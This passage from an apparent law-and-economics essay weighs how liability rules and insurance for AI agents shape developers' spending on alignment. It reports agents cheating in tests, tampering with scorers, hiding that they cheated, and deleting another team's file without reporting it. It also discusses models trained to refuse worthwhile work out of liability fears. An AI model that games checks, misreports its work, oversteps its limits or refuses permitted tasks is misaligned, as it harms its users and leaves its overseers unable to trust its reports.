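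Insurers also make "knock-for-knock" agreements, under which each insurer pays for its own customer's car after a collision, whoever was at fault, and doesn't pursue the other. This saves legal costs, and the gains and losses roughly cancel out over thousands of accidents. An insurer could do more harm by waiving its claims against a developer in exchange for data or a fee, because accidents would then cost the developer nothing extra. If the developer instead agreed to pay 40% of every loss without an investigation, it would have a strong reason to prevent accidents, and both sides would spend less on experts.

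An insurer that doesn't sue can often raise its premiums instead. Goudkamp notes that when recourse fails, British premium payers bear the cost of accidents even if an overseas company was responsible.

The examples of Allstate and the washing machine hoses show that insurers sometimes pursue manufacturers, but not how often or how much they recover. In a 2022 summary published by the Scottish Law Commission, Britain's law reform bodies said product liability was "likely to play only a limited role" in regulating self-driving, and urged the government to review how it applies to new technology.

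### Who holds the data

To decide whether to pay the cyclist, an insurer only needs to know whether the car was there and whether it was driving itself. To recover the money from the manufacturer, it has to find out why the car failed to stop, which may require sensor recordings and knowledge of the software. The manufacturer has that data and, because it doesn't want to be sued, has a reason to withhold it.

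The 2018 Act contains nothing about data. The law reform bodies recommended that firms keep basic records for 39 months and have a duty to give insurers the data they need to decide claims fairly. They also worried that a manufacturer might withhold data from other insurers to force customers to buy from its preferred one. The 2024 Act doesn't impose this duty, but lets the government add it through the authorization and licensing rules. The Department for Transport was still considering this when it asked for evidence in December 2025, and had not formally responded by late July 2026.

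Manufacturers told the department that they generally supported sharing data to settle who is liable, but wanted to limit it to what was necessary. CIR Magazine's *Automated Vehicles* describes their worry that insurers will go on "fishing expeditions" for defects. It also reports insurers' concern that they could end up paying for every accident if they can't get enough data to sue. *What data will insurers need to handle automated vehicle claims?* (Allchorne, 2026), a sponsored post by an adviser at the law firm DAC Beachcroft, suggests that insurers avoid requesting anything beyond core data where possible. That may help them pay victims quickly, but core data is unlikely to prove a defect.

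The same division exists with AI agents, so a legislature that copied the British scheme should give the insurer the access to logs and models that a deployer needs for recourse.

### Making the manufacturer solely responsible

The American law professors Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin proposed in 2019 to skip recourse. Once highly automated vehicles make up about a quarter of those on the road, their manufacturers would pay for all the injuries these vehicles cause, without proof of a defect. Claims to a fund financed by the manufacturers would replace ordinary lawsuits, much as workers' compensation replaced most lawsuits against employers.

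Holding the manufacturer directly liable is attractive because it would pay for every injury, instead of only the fraction that insurers recover. This makes sense if people in the car have little influence over its safety. They don't steer it, although an owner can still neglect the brakes or miss an update.

The argument is weaker for AI agents because deployers control permissions and approval steps. If the developer paid for everything, the broker would have little reason to limit permissions or require approval. The developer could require approval steps in its contracts, but it would have to check that thousands of customers were using them.

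Bertolini and the economist Massimo Riccaboni argue that liability rules influence which designs companies choose to build, as well as how carefully they build them. They call this the technology-selection effect.

This could happen under the British Act, which applies only if nobody needs to monitor the car. Goudkamp describes a car that still requires monitoring and hits a pedestrian because its technology fails too suddenly for the driver to react. The pedestrian has no claim under the Act or against the driver, who did nothing wrong. A manufacturer that expects to pay for accidents in fully self-driving cars might therefore keep selling cars that require a person to watch the road, even if people are bad at it.

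Developers of AI agents could respond in a similar way. If a developer is liable only for what an agent does on its own, it could design the agent to ask for approval at every step. After fifty harmless requests, a busy employee will approve the fifty-first without reading it. The developer would have moved the liability to the deployer without making the agent much safer. Strict deployer liability with recourse reduces this problem for the victim, who is paid no matter who approved the action. But the developer could still cite the employee's approval when the deployer seeks reimbursement.

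### The market for AI insurance

AI deployers can have a system like this only if insurers are willing to sell them policies, and in 2026 many American insurers were preparing to refuse.

Most existing business policies don't mention AI, so lawyers and insurers generally assume that they cover it. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) reports that more than sixty insurers applied that year for permission to exclude AI. State regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving the "actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, the broker could lose its cover if the shop blamed the agent, even wrongly.

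Insurers with permission to exclude AI won't necessarily use it. AIG, for example, said it had no current plans to use the exclusion it had applied for. But many standard policies already fit agents poorly. The Geneva Association, a think tank funded by insurers, compared fourteen kinds of AI risk with eight common types of business insurance. Of the 112 combinations, it marked 90 as excluded and only 13 as available. Cover for injuries and damage to physical property was among the easiest to find, but it does little for a broker whose AI agent deletes data.

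Specialist insurers have started to fill the gap. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its products in June 2026, and several start-ups sell policies specifically for AI. CSIS puts the maximum cover at $25 million to $50 million per customer. That is plenty for the broker, whose accident cost $1 million, but far too little for the largest developers. OpenAI reportedly had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks while facing claims for billions. Limits on cover are mainly a problem for developers and for losses that hit many businesses at once. A small deployer is more likely to have trouble with the price or with meeting the insurer's conditions.

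In the Geneva Association's survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries, more than 90% wanted cover for AI risks, and over two-thirds would pay at least 10% more for it.

### Pricing a model that keeps changing

To set a fair premium, an insurer has to estimate how often agents cause accidents and how much those accidents cost. According to CSIS, insurers don't know which models their customers use, what they use them for, or whether safeguards exist. The Lloyd's Market Association, a trade body for insurers, acknowledged that most answers to its 2025 survey reflected opinions rather than data.

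Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, thinks people make too much of the lack of loss data. He points out that every new risk lacks a loss history, and that attacking an AI system in a test is much cheaper than stressing a nuclear reactor. He thinks the rapid pace of change in the technology is a harder problem. Trout has an interest in the conclusion because he works for an AI insurance start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, although he did the research before joining.

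The freight example shows why he is probably right. Suppose an insurer covers a thousand businesses that use one model, each with a 1% yearly risk of an accident, and a thousand that use another model with half that risk. It expects ten losses a year from the first group and five from the second. But in about one year in eight, the safer model would have at least as many losses as the riskier one. After four years, the totals would be roughly forty and twenty, a fairly clear difference, but by then both developers would have replaced their models several times.

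Insurers therefore can't tell from accident records alone which model is safer. They would have to test the models, or combine accident reports from the whole industry. CSIS recommends a national database of AI incidents for this purpose. The database would also help with recourse, because several insurers could discover that the same fault caused their claims.

Better insurance pricing could also partly substitute for recourse. Deployers have reason to pay more for a safer model but can't easily tell which one is safer. They could tell from a lower premium, without anyone having to prove in court what had gone wrong inside either model.

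### Standards and audits

Insurers can also refuse to cover a business until it takes precautions. For the broker, these might include an approval step for deletions, a separate backup and logs that the agent can't edit. The insurer Beazley already asks customers how they govern AI, and Munich Re has evaluated a mortgage-screening tool whose performance it insures.

Trout argues that this has worked for other technologies. Insurers of early electrical equipment paid for safety standards, and cyber insurers now scan their customers' systems for weaknesses instead of relying on a yearly questionnaire. He also cites workers' compensation, which made employers clearly liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s. Injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, though factories were also modernizing in other ways.

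Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff are more skeptical, arguing that liability insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in ways that encourage firms to reduce safety risks. Trout concedes part of their case. After some cyberattacks, lawyers supplied by insurers stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the victim company, because the findings could have become evidence of negligence. This protected the insurer against a lawsuit but kept the company from learning how to prevent another attack.

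Strict liability would remove much of the insurer's reason to hide evidence of the broker's carelessness. The broker would have to pay the shop however careful it had been, so hiding the evidence would save the insurer little, and the insurer would need good evidence to recover from the developer. But an audit of the broker would mostly improve the broker's own behavior. To influence the model, the insurer would have to test it and vary premiums with the results, or bring recourse claims.

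### Should deployers have to buy cover?

Most proposals for compulsory AI insurance concern developers. CSIS reports that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called for governments to require AI companies to carry liability insurance, with nuclear power as the model. Trout would first encourage AI companies to insure each other through a jointly owned insurer, and would make cover for catastrophic harm compulsory if that failed. Neither proposal would do much for a shop if a freight broker's AI agent deleted its records.

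The shop's problem is more like the one that led Britain to make motor insurance compulsory in 1930. Many drivers could cause more harm than they could pay for, and the same is true of many small deployers. With compulsory cover, the shop could collect on a valid claim against the broker even if the broker couldn't pay it.

Enforcement would be difficult because nobody registers AI agents as governments register cars, but tool providers could do some of the checking. According to CSIS, most major oil ports turn away tankers that lack liability insurance. A company that runs a shared database could similarly refuse to let an agent edit other businesses' records unless its deployer showed proof of insurance. This wouldn't catch an agent that breaks in with stolen credentials, but it would cover most ordinary accidents like the broker's.

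A legislature would also have to avoid requiring insurance that nobody sells, because that would amount to a ban. It could start with agents that can spend other people's money or change their records, and require $1 million of cover per accident. Insurers already offer much larger policies, but they would still worry about a single fault that affects thousands of customers at once. An insurer that covers every business using a model is in the best position to prove that the model is defective, but it also loses the most if the model fails everywhere in the same week. The law could let insurers cap the total they owe for accidents caused by one fault, and leave losses above the cap to other arrangements.

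Finally, exclusions in the policy must not leave the victim unpaid. If insurers could exclude any alleged use of AI, the broker could comply with the law and still have no cover for the shop's claim. Under the British approach to altered software, the insurer would have to pay the shop first and could argue about the exclusions with the broker afterward.

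## When the choice of first payer changes what developers spend on alignment

Insurance can pay the shop its $1 million, but only the developer can retrain the model. The developer will pay for retraining if it receives enough of the benefit through lower damages or higher prices. Under certain conditions, the choice of first payer doesn't affect this decision, and lawmakers could choose whichever party is best for victims, but the market for AI agents doesn't meet those conditions today.

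### The irrelevance result

Geistfeld (1997), in *Products Liability*, sets out the argument in a simple model and cites Hamada (1976), in *Liability rules and income distribution in product liability*, for the result. Buyers care about a product's full price, which is what they pay the seller plus the harm they expect to bear. Suppose a unit costs *c* to make, the seller spends *x* on its safety, and it has a probability *q*(*x*) of causing a loss *L*. In a competitive market, the full price is

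*P* = *c* + *x* + *q*(*x*)*L*.

If buyers bear the loss, they choose the product with the lowest total of price and expected loss, so sellers spend on safety until the last dollar reduces expected losses by a dollar. If sellers bear the loss, they add the expected loss to their prices, and competition again favors the lowest total, so the product is equally safe.

In the freight case, suppose the developer could spend $2 million a year on alignment work that would cut each deployer's expected harm from $10,000 to $6,000. With a thousand deployers, that comes to $2,000 a year per deployer.

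| Who pays for accidents | Broker's yearly cost, current model | Broker's yearly cost, safer model |
|---|---|---|
| Broker | $20,000 price + $10,000 damages = $30,000 | $22,000 price + $6,000 damages = $28,000 |
| Developer | $30,000 price | $28,000 price |

The safer model saves the broker $2,000 under both rules, so a developer that offers it will win customers under both.

Even a developer with no rivals has a reason to offer the safer model. When the broker pays for accidents, the developer could charge $24,000 for that model and keep the $2,000 itself. Geistfeld explains that a monopolist selling to well-informed buyers does better by offering a safe product at a high price than by skimping on safety.

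The result is an application of the economist Ronald Coase's principle that liability rules don't affect how people use resources if they can make deals at no cost. Higgins calls this the "irrelevance principle" in *Products Liability Insurance, Moral Hazard, and Contributory Negligence*.

In Geistfeld's model the victim is the buyer, but the shop bought nothing from the broker or the developer. If neither has to pay the shop, its loss won't affect the price of the AI model. The result therefore applies only once the law makes one of them pay. It then implies that the broker and the developer will reach the same outcome whichever one the law picks.

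*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds a similar result for AI. In its mathematical model, a developer sells access to several competing businesses, and both sides can pay for extra safety training. If the businesses initially bear the whole cost of accidents and a regulator moves part of it to the developer, the developer raises its fees to match, and neither side changes its spending on safety. The model covers everyday errors, not catastrophes, and assumes everyone knows how safe the AI is.

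### Can deployers tell which model is safer?

The broker won't pay $22,000 for one model when it can get the other for $20,000 and can't tell them apart. Geistfeld explains that a seller facing poorly informed buyers keeps spending on safety only until another dollar would lower the buyers' *estimate* of their losses by less than a dollar. If safety work doesn't change that estimate, the seller has no reason to do any.

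Such accidents are so rare that the broker learns almost nothing from its own experience. It also can't rely on what an agent tells it. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and that all five cheated and most didn't admit it when asked.

Independent tests are starting to help. On December 1, 2026, the AI safety start-up Gray Swan launched a public record of how models behave in its tests. One test measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the system that scores them or crossing a boundary they should respect. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and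 didn't report it. The broker's agent did much the same thing to the shop.

The table gives results for five of the twenty models, from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, Faisal and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
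| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of this table is too large to ignore, but small differences mean less because each score averages 25 scenarios. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, so a single scenario could account for the difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

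The broker also can't calculate from the scores how much it would save by switching to a model that cheats less, because nobody has shown that expected harm is proportional to cheating. If it were, and the broker's $10,000 a year came from a model that cheated in 8% of runs, switching to one that cheated in 0.8% would save it $9,000. But most cheating does no damage to outsiders, and an agent can delete the wrong records without cheating.

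More testing would help, but no deployer has much reason to pay for it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes checking AI systems as a public good, because a deployer pays the full cost of its own checks while everyone shares the resulting knowledge. The problem gets worse when deployers bear only a fraction of the harm their agents cause.

Large customers may still do some testing for themselves. Geistfeld notes that if enough buyers compare products carefully, makers have a reason to offer safe ones to everyone. A bank that spends millions on AI can afford to test a model, and the broker benefits if it gets the same model. It would not benefit if the developer offered the safer version only to customers that asked for it.

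Even a well-informed broker might not pay more for a safer model if its insurer charges the same premium whichever model it uses. Geistfeld makes this point about health insurance, which rarely costs more for people who buy dangerous products. Insurers' difficulty in telling safer AI models from riskier ones therefore makes their pricing less accurate and also weakens developers' incentive to make models safer.

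### Can everyone pay, and is bargaining cheap?

Some deployers couldn't pay a $1 million claim. A firm that would go bankrupt after paying $200,000 has only $200,000 at stake, so it will undervalue a safer model. It also can't recover from the developer damages it never paid.

A developer may spend too little on safety because of how it bargains with deployers, even when everyone can pay and knows how safe the model is. In Tsoy's model, the developer spends money on safety first and negotiates its fees afterward. By then it can't get the money back, and each deployer will share only part of the gain. Suppose the safety work costs $2 million and saves each of 1,000 deployers $4,000. If the developer gets 40% of those savings, it collects $1.6 million and loses $400,000. The deployers would collectively be willing to pay more than $2 million, but they don't pay that much when they negotiate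 separately. Moving liability between the developer and the deployers doesn't help in Tsoy's model.

Zhang and Xu expect a similar shortfall from firms that provide agents, because platforms and other outsiders receive part of the benefit when an agent becomes safer.

A developer with a safe model could try to prove its safety by promising to cover its customers' losses, since a developer with a dangerous model couldn't afford the same promise. Geistfeld describes a 1980 economic model by Sanford Grossman in which buyers assume that any product without a full warranty is unsafe, so every maker has to offer a full warranty and a safe product.

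This hasn't happened with AI. The big developers' liability caps are similar, so the broker can't use them to tell which model is safest. Developers do have a legitimate reason to withhold a full warranty, since a broker that expects the developer to cover every loss may stop requiring approval for deletions.

### How much of the gain the developer captures

Three fractions determine how much of the benefit of its alignment work the developer receives:

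- *s* is the share of the harm that deployers can pay for.
- *r* is the effective recourse share, the fraction of their payments that deployers recover from the developer.
- *v* is the share of the deployers' remaining savings that they notice and pay for through higher prices.

If the work prevents a dollar of harm, deployers pay out *s* less. The developer reimburses *r* of that amount, so it saves *sr*. The deployers save the other *s*(1 − *r*) and pass on a fraction *v* of it in the price. Altogether the developer captures

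*s*[*r* + (1 − *r*)*v*].

If *s* and *v* are both 1, this becomes *r* + (1 − *r*) = 1. The developer receives the whole benefit whatever the value of *r*, which is the irrelevance result again. It earns the full $4 million through higher prices if there is no recourse, and saves $4 million in damages if recourse is complete.

Now suppose that *s* = 0.8, *r* = 0.15 and *v* = 0.2. These values are illustrative, and 15% recourse is far more than a small deployer could expect under standard contracts. The developer captures

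0.8 × (0.15 + 0.85 × 0.2) = 0.256,

or 25.6% of the $4 million. The money divides as follows:

| Who benefits | Amount |
|---|---|
| Developer, through lower recourse payments | $480,000 |
| Developer, through higher prices | $544,000 |
| Deployers | $2,176,000 |
| Victims whom deployers couldn't have paid | $800,000 |

The developer would receive about $1.02 million for work that costs $2 million, so it doesn't do the work, even though doing it would leave everyone together $2 million better off.

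The developer needs to capture at least half of the gain. Making every deployer able to pay would raise the developer's share to only 32%. To reach half, recourse would have to rise to about 53% if nothing else changed, or deployers would have to notice and pay for about 56% of their savings.

Recourse matters most when deployers can't tell how safe an agent is. Raising *r* from 15% to 45% is worth an extra $768,000 to a developer that does the alignment work if *v* is 0.2, but only $192,000 if *v* is 0.8. When *v* is high, customers would already pay for most of the improvement, so the developer needs less added incentive from the courts.

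The formula simplifies the market by treating *r* and *v* as separate. Customers who could see the developer's damages falling might demand a discount, as they do in Tsoy's model. The formula therefore fits best where customers know little about safety, because the developer can then keep what it saves in damages.

### When the deployer can prevent harm too

The discussion so far has assumed that only the developer can reduce the risk. Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2022), in *The Law and Economics of AI Liability*, observe that autonomous AI systems shift control from users to producers. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, interprets their work and other research as showing that developers can usually avoid harm at the lowest cost. The operator can do less to prevent harm as the AI becomes more autonomous, or as the developer comes to know much more about it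 than the operator does.

For now, deployers of agents like the broker's can still do a lot to prevent harm. Suppose a deployer can pay someone $1,800 a year to approve its agent's deletions, and this prevents $3,000 a year in expected harm. If this reduction adds to the one from alignment work, the two together would cut each deployer's expected harm from $10,000 to $3,000.

The developer is the cheaper avoider, since it spends 50 cents to prevent each dollar of harm and deployers spend 60 cents. But both precautions are worth taking, because the developer's alignment work alone produces a net benefit of $2 million a year, deployers' oversight produces $1.2 million, and the two together produce $3.2 million. A rule that puts the whole loss on the cheaper avoider would give up the benefit of oversight.

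If deployers can always pay (*s* = 1) but can't see safety at all (*v* = 0), no level of recourse produces both alignment work and oversight. The developer captures only *r* of the $4 million, so it does the alignment work only if recourse is at least 50%. A deployer keeps 1 − *r* of the $3,000 that oversight saves, so it pays $1,800 for oversight only if recourse is at most 40%.

| Recourse share | Does the developer do the work? | Do deployers pay for oversight? | Net benefit per year |
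|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | No | Yes | $1.2 million |
| 45% | No | No | $0 |
| 50% | Yes | No | $2 million |

Each side's precaution is worth its cost, but no fixed split of liability leads both sides to take care. The developer would need to bear at least 50% of the loss and the deployer at least 60%, which adds up to 110%. The worst choice is a compromise in which the developer bears more than 40% but less than 50%, because then neither side takes care.

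A little transparency can solve this problem. If deployers notice a fifth of what alignment saves them and pay the developer for it, the developer needs recourse of only 37.5%, because prices already provide part of its reward. Any recourse share between 37.5% and 40% then leads both sides to take care. That range is too narrow for a legislature to target, but it would widen as public tests improved.

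As agents become more autonomous, oversight may cost more or prevent less harm. If the approval step prevented only $1,500 of harm, it wouldn't be worth its $1,800 cost, and the law would no longer need to give the deployer an incentive to pay for it. Making the developer bear the whole loss would then be a better rule. Buiten and colleagues' observation about control therefore supports developer liability more strongly for future agents than for the broker's agent today.

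### Making recourse depend on care

Both sides can have strong incentives if the amount of recourse depends on how they behaved. Suppose the developer must reimburse deployers in full if it skipped worthwhile alignment work, and owes them nothing if it did the work. If deployers use oversight, skipping the work would expose the developer to $7 million a year in claims, so it spends the $2 million to do it. The deployers then bear all the remaining losses, so each has the full $3,000 incentive to pay for oversight.

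This works even if courts make some mistakes. Suppose a careless developer pays 50% of the losses, and a careful one still pays 20% because some courts wrongly find it at fault. The careless developer pays $3.5 million, while the careful one pays $2.6 million, including $600,000 in claims and $2 million for alignment work. Deployers keep 80% of the $3,000 that oversight saves, or $2,400, which is still more than the $1,800 it costs. But if courts can't tell careful developers from careless ones, both pay the same share and the rule is no better than a fixed split.

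To apply this rule, a court has to know what alignment work was possible, what it would have cost, how much harm it would have prevented and whether the developer did it. The court must also consider all of the developer's customers. Spending $2 million on the work is worthwhile because it would prevent $4 million of losses every year across a thousand businesses, but it seems wasteful if the court looks only at the shop's $1 million loss.

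Courts may set the standard too low, especially if every developer has skipped the same work, making the omission look normal. A developer also has little reason to go beyond the standard. If it discovers a new training method that no court has heard of, it can't be at fault for not using it. This is a serious weakness for alignment because the most valuable methods may not exist yet. A developer that always pays a share of the losses has a reason to look for new ones.

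It may be better to judge the deployer's care instead. The developer would owe a share of every loss, regardless of fault, but only to deployers that had taken sensible precautions. With *s* = 1 and *v* = 0, any recourse share of at least 50% would then work. The developer would do the alignment work to reduce its payments, and deployers would pay for oversight to keep their recourse. The shop would still get its money, because the condition would affect only who pays in the end.

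A court can check whether the broker required approval for deletions far more easily than it can judge how the developer trained the agent. However, *The Law and Economics of AI Liability* points out that it is difficult to define what monitoring users should do. A regulator could help by publishing a short list of precautions for each kind of agent, but it would have to update the list and avoid requiring approvals that people would grant without reading the request.

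### The rules compared

The next table returns to the more realistic case in which deployers can pay 80% of what they owe and notice a fifth of their savings. It assumes that liability to the victim is strict under every rule and that the developer can always pay. "Developer's gain" is what the developer receives for alignment work that costs $2 million. "Deployer's gain" is what each deployer receives for oversight that costs $1,800.

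| Rule | Developer's gain | Deployer's gain | Who takes care? | Share of loss victims recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer only | $640,000 | $2,400 | Deployers | 80% |
| Deployer, with 15% recourse | $1.02 million | $2,040 | Deployers | 80% |
| Deployer, with 45% recourse | $1.79 million | $1,320 | Nobody | 80% |
| Deployer, with 55% recourse only if it used oversight | $2.05 million | $3,720 | Both | 80% |
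| Developer only | $4 million | $0 | Developer | 100% |
| Joint and several, developer's final share 40% | $2.46 million | $1,440 | Developer | 100% |
| Joint and several, deployers indemnify developer | $1.44 million | $2,400 | Deployers | 100% |

Developer-only liability gives the developer the strongest reason to do the work, but it gives deployers no reason to pay for oversight.

Joint and several liability gives the developer more reason to spend on alignment than its 40% share suggests, because the developer also has to cover what deployers can't pay. But this effect depends heavily on the contract. If deployers have to indemnify the developer, the developer gains less from alignment work than the work costs, and the result is much closer to deployer-only liability.

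The third row shows that strengthening recourse can make things worse. Better evidence and no liability cap could plausibly raise the recourse share from 15% to 45%, but in this example deployers then give up oversight and the developer still doesn't do the alignment work. A legislature that strengthens recourse should therefore make it available only to deployers who take precautions.

Only one rule in the table leads both developers and deployers to take care, and it requires 55% recourse, which is more than those two reforms could achieve. A legal presumption that the model caused the harm might close the gap. Alternatively, 45% recourse would be enough if deployers noticed and paid for about a third of their savings instead of a fifth.

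These results depend on what the precautions cost. If the alignment work cost $1 million, even 15% recourse would be just enough to justify it. If it cost $5 million, it wouldn't be worth doing under any rule.

### Safety standards for deployers alone

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how regulating only the businesses that use AI, and not its developers, can reduce safety. In the paper's mathematical model, a developer brings a technology to some level of safety, and a specialist firm then adapts it and can make it safer. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two firms share the revenue.

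In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the firms split the revenue evenly, the model gives these results:

| Minimum standard | Safety the developer adds | Safety the specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
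| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With no standard, the specialist would add only 0.25, so the developer has a reason to contribute. Once the law requires the specialist to reach 0.49, the developer can add nothing and rely on the specialist. The product ends up slightly less safe than without the law, and the specialist loses nearly all of its profit.

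Standards for both firms avoid this problem. They double the level of safety and leave both firms better off, because each can count on the other to invest. Without a law, the firms might promise each other to invest more, but the specialist would gain by breaking its promise after the developer had invested.

In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard for downstream firms never backfires by leading the developer to spend less. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues making simpler assumptions about costs and not modeling competition and bargaining directly. Neither model uses data from real firms, so it is hard to say how common the effect would be.

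Both models deal mainly with minimum standards rather than damages. A strictly liable deployer saves money by preventing any additional accident, however safe its system already is. A negligence rule is more like a minimum standard, because a deployer that meets the standard of care owes nothing. Laufer and colleagues' result is therefore a reason to worry about a rule that makes only deployers liable, and only when they are careless.

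The result also fits a fine-tuner better than the broker, because a fine-tuner can do some of the safety training that a developer has skipped. If a developer relied on the broker to make up for the developer's lack of effort, some dangers would remain because the broker can't do that training.

### How developers might respond badly

A developer can also reduce what it pays without making its model safer, and some ways of doing so would make the model less useful or accidents harder to investigate.

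A developer that has to pay for all the harm its model causes could train the model to refuse too much. Suppose a cleanup job is worth $300 to the broker and earns the developer $20, but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying $1 million of someone else's records. The job is worth doing, since the expected harm is only $100. But the developer would lose $80 on average, so it would have to charge the broker at least $80 more or have the model refuse. Developers that charge by the amount of text a model processes can't easily price each job's risk, so they may choose refusal. With 15% recourse, the developer would expect to pay only $15 for the harm, so it would accept the job.

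This danger is limited because the broker notices when its agent refuses to work and can switch to another developer. But if every developer faces the same liability, their agents may all refuse the same jobs.

Stronger recourse also gives the developer more reason to hide evidence. If a thousand deployers together pay victims $8 million a year, raising the recourse share from 15% to 45% costs the developer another $2.4 million a year. The developer could save more by making accidents impossible to trace than by paying $2 million for alignment work. To do that, it might keep logs for only a few days, or replace a model soon after an accident. A recourse statute could borrow the European product liability directive's presumption against companies that withhold evidence, and extend it to developers that failed to keep the evidence.

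A developer could also use contract terms to avoid recourse claims. It could forbid customers to let agents edit other people's records, keep selling to freight brokers, and cite the ban whenever a broker sought recourse. Some restrictions do prevent accidents, particularly if the developer builds them into its software. The statute could let a developer rely on a restriction only if the developer had made a real effort to enforce it.

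Better public tests could also lead developers to improve their scores instead of their models. Suppose $200,000 of extra training would halve a model's cheating score but prevent only $50,000 of harm a year. If the better score persuaded a thousand deployers to pay $500 more each, the developer would earn $500,000 from training that was hardly worth doing. Gray Swan makes it harder to train for the test by keeping its questions private so that they don't end up in training data, but a developer can still write similar scenarios and train its model on those.

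Deployers pay for the safety they can see, but a model may behave differently in use. Recourse is therefore still useful even when public tests are good, because if an agent loses a shop's records, the developer has to pay for the loss however well its model scored.

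## Harms larger than a deployer can pay

If the freight broker has $200,000 when its agent destroys $1 million of the shop's records, the shop recovers a fifth of its loss and the broker goes out of business. The broker is *judgment-proof*, meaning too poor or too thinly insured to pay the damages it owes. The result that the choice of first payer doesn't matter doesn't hold when some parties are judgment-proof. Pommey (2026) shows in a mathematical model that it then matters which party the law penalizes.

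### What the broker has at stake

The standard analysis is Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A party with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because it can't lose more than it has. The broker can lose at most $200,000, so a 1% yearly chance of owing $1 million has an expected cost to it of $2,000 a year instead of $10,000. The $3,000 approval step that halves the risk would save the broker only $1,000 instead of $5,000, so it doesn't install it.

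The broker also has little reason to buy insurance. A fair premium for $1 million of cover would be $10,000 a year, and $8,000 of that would pay for losses that otherwise fall on the shop. In Shavell's model, a firm that cares only about its average costs never buys such a policy, and a firm that dislikes risk buys one only if it has enough assets to protect.

Shavell found that the problem is less severe under negligence, because a careful firm owes nothing. Under strict liability, the $3,000 approval step pays for itself only if the broker has at least $600,000 to lose. Under negligence, $300,000 is enough, provided courts treat the step as reasonable care. But if a careful broker's agent wipes the shop's records anyway, the shop recovers nothing under negligence.

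The broker's inability to pay also limits what the developer owes. If recourse covers only what the broker has paid, the developer can never owe more than $200,000, even if the accident was entirely its fault. With a 40% share, it would owe $80,000 instead of $400,000. It might owe nothing, because American contribution rules generally let a firm recover only what it has paid beyond its own share, and the broker would have paid less than its $500,000 share.

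A statute could fix this by basing recourse on what the broker *owes*. The broker, or whoever winds up its affairs, could then claim the developer's full $400,000 and pass it to the shop, which would recover $600,000 instead of $200,000.

### Thinly funded companies

A rich firm can make itself judgment-proof on purpose. Suppose a logistics group worth $50 million runs its booking agent through a subsidiary that has only $50,000. The group's expected cost from accidents falls from $10,000 to $500 a year, because company law normally protects a parent from its subsidiary's debts. It could also create a separate subsidiary for each office, so that one bankruptcy wouldn't affect the others.

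A business owner can limit what injured people can collect by splitting the business among companies with few assets. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a man had allegedly divided his New York taxi fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum $10,000 of insurance. The state's highest court held that this alone didn't make him personally liable to a pedestrian whom one of the cabs had hit.

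Shavell suggests extending liability to parties that have money and can control the injurer. Defining "deployer" carefully would achieve much of this. If an agent handles a corporate group's own bookings, the group would count as the deployer, whichever subsidiary signed the contract. The definition wouldn't help when the deployer is an independent broker with little money.

The law could require every deployer to hold $1 million in assets, but Shavell objects that such a rule excludes firms that could afford the average cost of their accidents. The broker might easily afford a $10,000 premium but be unable to set aside $1 million.

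### One flaw, a thousand accidents

So far, each deployer's accidents have been separate. Now suppose the developer releases an update that makes agents delete whole blocks of storage when they hit an access error, and all one thousand deployers suffer the same $1 million accident in one week. The victims lose $1 billion. If each deployer has $200,000, together they can pay only $200 million.

If this happened once in a century, the average loss would still be $10 million a year, the same as with separate accidents. But an insurer collecting $10 million a year in premiums would need a hundred years of premiums to pay for that week. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists a bounded maximum loss among the conditions that make a risk insurable, and a shared flaw can make the maximum very large.

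Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that three model providers account for over 80% of deployments. Their example is a 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, which OpenAI withdrew about a week later. They also see reasons for optimism. Providers run several families of models that fail in different ways, many application developers keep a second provider's model ready, and developers fix flaws quickly. A backup model protects well against an outage, but it does little if the first model deletes records before anyone notices a problem.

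Agents can also trigger failures in each other without sharing a flaw, as trading programs have caused sudden market crashes by reacting to one another. Trout and colleagues expect that at most fifty people worldwide study such failures full-time.

Insurers currently protect themselves with low limits and exclusions. Trout and colleagues recommend that, for now, insurers exclude shared losses they can't insure, such as those from failures of upstream model providers. That makes sense for an insurer, but it could leave the broker without cover for an accident that bankrupts other deployers at the same time.

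### Who should pay the shortfall

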